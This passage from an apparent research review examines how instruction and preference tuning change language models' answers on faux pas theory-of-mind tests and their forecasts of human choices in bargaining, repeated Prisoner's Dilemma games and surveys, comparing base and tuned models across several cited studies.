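Each model answered 90 times per version, and 900 new participants answered once each. Compared with the neutral version, both GPT models chose "didn't know" more often after the insult and "knew" more often after the question about poetry, as people did. The table gives the percentage of responses that reported an inappropriate remark, and the percentage that didn't choose between "knew" and "didn't know":

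| | Remark: insult | Remark: neutral | Remark: speaker knows | Unsure: insult | Unsure: neutral | Unsure: speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 | 7 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 reported an inappropriate remark every time, even when Amanda only asked where the bar was. It also didn't choose "knew" significantly more often when she asked about the poetry than when she asked about the bar. Its near-perfect score on the original test is therefore poor evidence of understanding, because a model can get every story right by always answering that the speaker didn't know.

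Llama 2 was somewhat sensitive to the stories, since it chose "didn't know" more often after the insult than in the neutral version. The evidence that the hint about poetry had no effect on its answers is inconclusive. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, was 0.56, where 1 favours neither.

### Did GPT-4 infer the answer and withhold it?

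The control stories show that GPT-4 could infer what a speaker probably knew when it had to compare two possibilities, but not that it had already done so when it answered the original question. The new wording states both possibilities and requires a ranking, so it may have prompted an inference that the original wording didn't.

A result in the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* makes this a real possibility. The researchers rescored the original responses, giving credit to any that mentioned the right answer as plausible, such as "Lisa might not have known". Scores barely rose, so GPT-4's failed responses seldom mentioned the answer it was supposedly holding back.

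Strachan and colleagues write in one place that the models avoid committing to the most likely explanation, and in another that they don't make such inferences spontaneously. The first would be a change of expression, while the second is closer to a failure of access. Examining GPT-4's internal states while it answers the original question could help distinguish the two, but outside researchers can't do this because the model is closed.

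GPT-4's explanations for its correct answers were also weak. They were most often circular. One example was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realizing that Jill had just bought them. Few explanations used the obvious argument that Lisa would have been more tactful if she had known. But a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the control stories are better evidence that GPT-4 used the relevant details.

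*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) found a similar gap between inferring and acting. It turned 20 faux pas stories into a task in which GPT-4 had to choose which character to support emotionally. A general prompt that structured the model's reasoning worked far better than the other prompts tested. This also suggests that GPT-4 had an ability it didn't always use by default.

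### Is caution the cause?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 hesitated because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. One referee likewise attributed the low score to safety training. Another objected that such caution should also have lowered GPT-4's score on the hinting test, because a story never states what a hint means. The researchers replied that the hinting test invites speculation, while the faux pas test requires a firm conclusion.

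That reply is plausible. "Did Lisa know?" sounds like a question about the facts of the story, and "it doesn't say" is a natural answer. But the researchers offered this distinction after seeing the results, and no experiment tested it. A simple check would be to ask about hints in the same yes-or-no form.

In the control stories, GPT-4 was unsure far more often than people were, and most often in the neutral version, where the speaker's words gave no clue. This fits fairly well with the explanation that GPT-4 needs more evidence than people do before committing to an answer.

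The other models' results fit less well with the idea that RLHF made GPT-4 cautious. The Llama 2 chat models had also been through RLHF, yet the 70-billion-parameter version never gave noncommittal answers in the control stories. GPT-3.5 gave them constantly under the original wording but never in the control stories. RLHF can also make a model overconfident, as GPT-4's calibration suggests. So preference training doesn't make models cautious in general. If training caused GPT-4's caution, it probably did so by rewarding something specific, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for anyone to check.

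Holl-Etten and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the single most likely answer. In November 2023 it scored 92% on an adult version of the faux pas test, close to the 95% an earlier study had found for adults. But their test gave one point for each of six questions per story, and only one asked what the speaker knew. A model that always got the other five right and got that one right 60% of the time would score 93%, so the two studies could have measured the same behaviour.

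Some of the detailed scores also fit this possibility. On two of the nine stories, GPT-4 got exactly 50 of 60 points in both English and German, as it would if it missed the same question in all ten runs. The published scores don't show which question it missed.

The instruction didn't stop GPT-4 from hedging either. Words such as "maybe" appeared in about 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones. On a second set of stories, it hedged in nearly a third of its answers, while people had hedged in about 6% of theirs. Holl-Etten and colleagues note that the hedging could reflect real uncertainty or just a style the model learned in training.

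### The missing base model

All the models in Strachan and colleagues' study were tuned. A referee asked for a comparison of models with and without RLHF, and the researchers added three sizes of Llama 2, but only the chat versions. The study therefore provides evidence that GPT-4's ability to infer an answer differs from its readiness to commit to one, but it can't show that tuning caused the difference. The base version of GPT-4 might have replied "it doesn't say" just as often, since reading-comprehension exercises on the web sometimes offer that answer.

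A better comparison would give the three versions of each control story to a base model and to its tuned version after each stage of training. Researchers would measure how often each model gives an unclear answer, and separately the log odds of "no" against "yes". Here are invented probabilities for the question about Lisa:

| Model | "No" | "Yes" | "Unclear" | Log odds of "no" against "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
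| Base | 55% | 15% | 30% | 1.30 |
| Tuned | 22% | 6% | 72% | 1.30 |

Tuning multiplied the odds of "unclear" by six and left the preference for "no" over "yes" unchanged. If the log odds of "no" over "yes" also changed between versions of a story in the same way in both models, tuning would have changed only how the model expresses its inference. If the base model's log odds were the same for every version, tuning would probably have improved the inference itself. Repeating this comparison after each training stage would show whether the caution comes from instruction tuning or preference training.

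Existing comparisons don't answer this question. The studies of base and tuned models on false belief stories compared only the probabilities of two places, so the models could not answer "unclear". Van Duijn and colleagues also tested non-literal language, but their study included only one matched pair, Falcon and its tuned version. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points this out and calls for experiments on whether these abilities come from pretraining or from tuning.

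### Human-like answers or human-like computation

Whether GPT-4 failed the faux pas test depends on what the test is for. Hu, Sosa and Ullman say a model can be judged on whether it attributes the same beliefs and intentions to a character as people do, or on whether it uses the same kind of computation to do so. They argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models largely because they don't specify which standard they are using.

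A system can easily pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists test whether an animal recognizes itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognizing itself. Llama 2's success on the original faux pas stories may be similar.

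GPT-4 failed the original test if the standard is answering as people do, because most people say that Lisa didn't know. But its answer of "unclear" is weak evidence about whether it processes the story as people do. GPT-4 might infer Lisa's ignorance much as a person would and then apply a stricter rule about what to assert. It might also rely on a shortcut, such as a learned association between insults and unaware speakers. The control stories make the crudest shortcuts unlikely, but a model could still pass them by associating certain kinds of remark with knowledge or ignorance.

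Hu and colleagues prefer the computational standard and warn that a model can fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Having to guess when a story leaves something out could be such a demand. The standard of human-like answers still matters for people who use these models. Holl-Etten and colleagues were interested in whether a model could help autistic people interpret social situations, and a heavily hedged answer leaves the user to decide what a remark meant.

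The choice of standard also affects how the effect of tuning is described. If a base model answered "no" and its tuned version answered "unclear" from the same inference, tuning would appear to have reduced social understanding on a test of human-like answers, but not on a test of the computation behind them.

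## Predicting human choices in games

Researchers can also test a model's social knowledge by having it predict what people did. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Tuned models tended to do better when there was no history of play to react to.

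The title refers to an old distinction in economics and psychology between normative theories, which describe what people ought to do, and descriptive theories, which describe what they actually do. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning makes a model better at the first and worse at the second.

### The games and the scoring

The decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects.
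- In persuasion (3,180), a seller who profits from every sale describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy.
- In negotiation (1,182), the person accepts a price, rejects it or deals with someone else.
- In the repeated matrix games (3,900), 195 people played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

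The opponents were all language models or followed moves worked out from GPT-4, though the participants didn't know this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play, followed by the start of an answer in a fixed format, and read the probabilities of the possible decisions as the next word. Suppose a model gives "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with the rest on other words. Its prediction is

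$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.36} = 0.60$$

A model's score for a kind of game is the correlation between these predictions and the actual decisions, coded as 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 otherwise. The model with the higher score wins the comparison. Adding 20 points to every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so the score depends on how well the predictions track when people cooperate, not on whether they are uniformly too high.

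The researchers dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the possible decisions, or if both correlations were below 0.3. These filters removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without the filters, base models still won 380 to 100, a smaller margin than the ratio of nearly ten to one with them.

### Base models win once there is a history

The table gives wins for base models first and tuned models second. The totals differ because the filters apply to each column separately.

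| Game | All rounds | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | – | – |

Of the three first-round reversals, only the one in bargaining is statistically significant. The matrix games have no first-round figure because everyone faces the same two situations at the start.

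Some differences are large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, compared with −0.03 for the tuned version. But even the base models' correlations rarely exceeded 0.5, so neither kind of model predicts individual decisions well. The 213 wins are far from independent, because every pair predicts the same decisions and many of the models are closely related.

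Shapira and colleagues then tested two settings with no history. On 2,416 one-shot matrix games, where each player chooses once, tuned models won 57 to 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7, they won 62 to 28.

Both reversals are less secure than the main result. The paper's appendix lists no correlation above 0.16 for any model on the one-shot games, so the filter, which excludes pairs in which both models are below 0.3, should have removed every pair on those games. Either the table or the analysis must contain a mistake.

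The lottery correlations look sound, but they suggest a different reason for the tuned models' lead. Tuning may have helped weaker models understand the question, which has little to do with whether people choose lotteries as they should. Many base models could barely do the task. The base version of Gemma 7B, for example, scored 0.12, while its tuned version scored 0.61. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, which mostly handled the task well, the base model scored higher in 12 and the tuned model in two.

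### A player who retaliates

The data for the matrix games come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

Here are six rounds with an invented player who starts by cooperating, retaliates if the opponent defects, and forgives once the opponent cooperates again. The last two columns give two invented models' predictions of whether the player will cooperate.

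| Round | Opponent's last move | Player's choice | Model that follows the history | Model that favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cooperate | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Cooperated | Cooperate | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | Defected | Defect | 30% | 95% |
| 4 | Defected | Defect | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | Cooperated | Cooperate | 55% | 85% |
| 6 | Cooperated | Cooperate | 65% | 95% |

The model that favours cooperation gives the better forecast in round 1, when the player has nothing to retaliate against. In rounds 3 and 4 it still predicts the move an adviser might recommend for rebuilding trust, and is badly wrong. Its correlation with the player's choices is −0.16, compared with 0.96 for the other model. Lowering all its predictions by 30 points wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't drop when the opponent defects.

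### What people should do and what they do

Shapira and colleagues' explanation rests on three premises:

1. Preference training rewards answers that raters approve of, and raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate behaviour.
2. This moves probability towards such behaviour even when the model is predicting someone else's choice.
3. People stay fairly close to the recommended behaviour in simple one-off decisions, but over repeated rounds they bluff, retaliate and respond to reputations.

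Together these would explain both the main result and the reversals.

The premise about raters is plausible, but the study didn't ask any raters to judge moves in games. It also treats two different standards as normative: what raters like and the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium is mutual defection, but a rater would probably prefer cooperation. The direct evidence for a normative shift concerns the equilibrium. In one-shot games, tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for base models. This supports a shift towards textbook answers more than a shift towards what raters approve of.

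Tuned models don't always play as raters would probably like. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. A model's own play also predicts human choices poorly. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models played repeated games, and none cooperated at the same rate as people.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, training makes high-reward responses more probable, but a correct forecast of bad behaviour could earn a high reward too. Someone who asks how an angry customer will react wants an accurate prediction, even if the customer is likely to behave badly. The premise holds only if a model trained to favour good conduct also favours it when forecasting what people will do, which the formula doesn't imply.

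The evidence for the last premise covers only the one-shot games, where people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. Shapira and colleagues report no comparable figure for the repeated games.

### Format, sharper probabilities or neglected history

The main comparison gave base models plain text and tuned models their own chat template. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. These ratios are lower than the main comparison's 9.7 to 1, so prompt format may have contributed something, but it can't explain most of the effect.

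Another possible cause is that tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that tuned models assign much lower probability to human dialogue than to their own text, while base models assign about equal probability to both. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists several proposed causes of this narrowing, including a bias towards typical text in preference data.

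However, sharper probabilities alone explain the games result poorly. Tripling every log odds in the example would leave the history-following model's correlation at about 0.97. Sharpening also rarely turns a clearly positive correlation clearly negative, yet Llama-3-70B's correlation in bargaining fell from 0.35 before tuning to −0.36 after. The tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

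*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports consistent evidence from a much larger collection of experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. It scored models by the probability they gave to each person's response, a measure that heavily penalizes overconfidence. Tuned models' top choices also matched people's responses less often than base models' did. Overconfidence alone shouldn't change a model's top choice, so it can't be the whole explanation. The gap between base and tuned versions also grew from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

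A harder explanation to rule out is that tuned models simply give less weight to the history of play. Such models would do well in the first round and fall behind later, as the normative explanation also predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tuned models were slightly ahead over the first three rounds (20 to 12, not significant), but base models won 93 to 23 over the next four. Ignoring the history should push a correlation towards zero rather than below it, so the strongly negative scores suggest that some tuned models do use the history but make the wrong predictions from it.

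Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs passed the filters. A more direct test would change only the opponent's last move from cooperation to defection and measure how far each model's log odds shift. The log odds would barely shift in a tuned model that makes little use of the history, but they might shift strongly in the wrong direction in one with a normative bias, for instance toward an attempt at reconciliation.

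### Describing people and imitating them

Studies of simulated survey respondents have reached opposing results, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained the answers. A model can answer as one person many times, or estimate in a single reply what percentage of people would choose each option.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 59 questions from a US survey about the economy. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and people's, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The base version is first and the tuned version second.

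| Model | Answering as individuals | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.236 / 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.278 / 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.223 / 0.185 |

When they answer as individuals, the base models score barely better than the 0.271 that comes from giving every option the same share. They captured which political and social groups resemble each other but understated the differences between them. Tuned models roughly doubled the differences between groups, which looks like stereotyping.

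The two larger tuned models gave better estimates than their base versions despite being much worse imitators, so at least some knowledge of how opinions vary must have survived tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o. When they asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, though it could state the split correctly. The prompt contained those numbers, so their survey test is better evidence. On 100 questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates were at a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for its answers in the roles of 100 different people.

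Jang and colleagues also measured the narrowing across OLMo 2's training. The average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training alone doesn't cause this, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code did slightly better than its base model.

In *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters beat their base versions across 20 datasets of surveys and experiments. This result is compatible with Grief-Albert and colleagues' findings on games, despite the apparent contradiction, because the researchers tested each kind of model with the method that suits it. The tuned models estimated percentages, while the researchers read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the options.

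Tuning helped most on questions where people largely agree, raising scores by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting equal shares. It lowered scores where people were almost evenly divided. Hu and colleagues estimate that narrower predictions lowered tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while everything else about tuning raised them by 6.46. These estimates assume that nothing else affects both the spread of the predictions and their accuracy, which is difficult to guarantee.

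A model's estimates may also be accurate because it memorized published results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested current GPT and Claude models, among others, and measured how many real respondents would be needed to match each model's accuracy. The best model matched 75 respondents on questions that appeared in several survey reports, but only 28 on questions that appeared once.

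### Can a prompt restore the forecast?

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning didn't destroy the relevant knowledge, since a model with general damage wouldn't win on one-shot games and lotteries. Those wins rule out uniform damage, but the model could have lost its knowledge of retaliation and still understand lotteries.

None of the prompts tested restored the instruction-tuned models' ability to predict human choices. In bargaining and negotiation games, base models still predicted choices better than tuned models, by 105 comparisons to 3 when the prompt asked what a participant had decided and by 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. But these prompts all required an immediate one-word decision. None asked the model to reason first or to estimate how many people would retaliate, which is the method that worked for surveys.

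More elaborate prompting can make a tuned model's choices in one-shot games more like people's. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had tuned models play 121 games that more than 500 people had already played. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose immediately, its cooperation looked almost random. When a prompt led it through the reasoning step by step and a second model discarded illogical answers, it closely matched the human pattern across games and cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for people. The same procedure made Qwen2.5-7B follow the Nash equilibrium instead, so reasoning doesn't reliably make a tuned model more human-like. The study didn't test base models or repeated games.

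Akata and colleagues provide the best evidence that a tuned model can understand an opponent without using that understanding. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a player who alternated between the two options, because it kept choosing its preferred one. The researchers confirmed that it could predict the other player's moves, and when they asked it to do so before choosing, it coordinated better, including with real people.

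Further training can also improve forecasts. Centaur, a Llama model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicted responses better in experiments it hadn't seen, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. But training on human choices may teach new knowledge as well as restore the old. It can also favour one method over the other. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Centaur was second best at imitating how people's answers vary but worst at estimating percentages.

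A fairly simple experiment is still missing for the games. Researchers would show a tuned model the history up to a defection, ask what percentage of people would retaliate, and compare its estimates with the base model's probabilities on the same decisions. If the estimates tracked people's choices about as well as the base model's probabilities did, tuning would have changed how the model uses its knowledge of retaliation. If the estimates failed under many different prompts, with and without reasoning, it would become more plausible that tuning had erased that knowledge.
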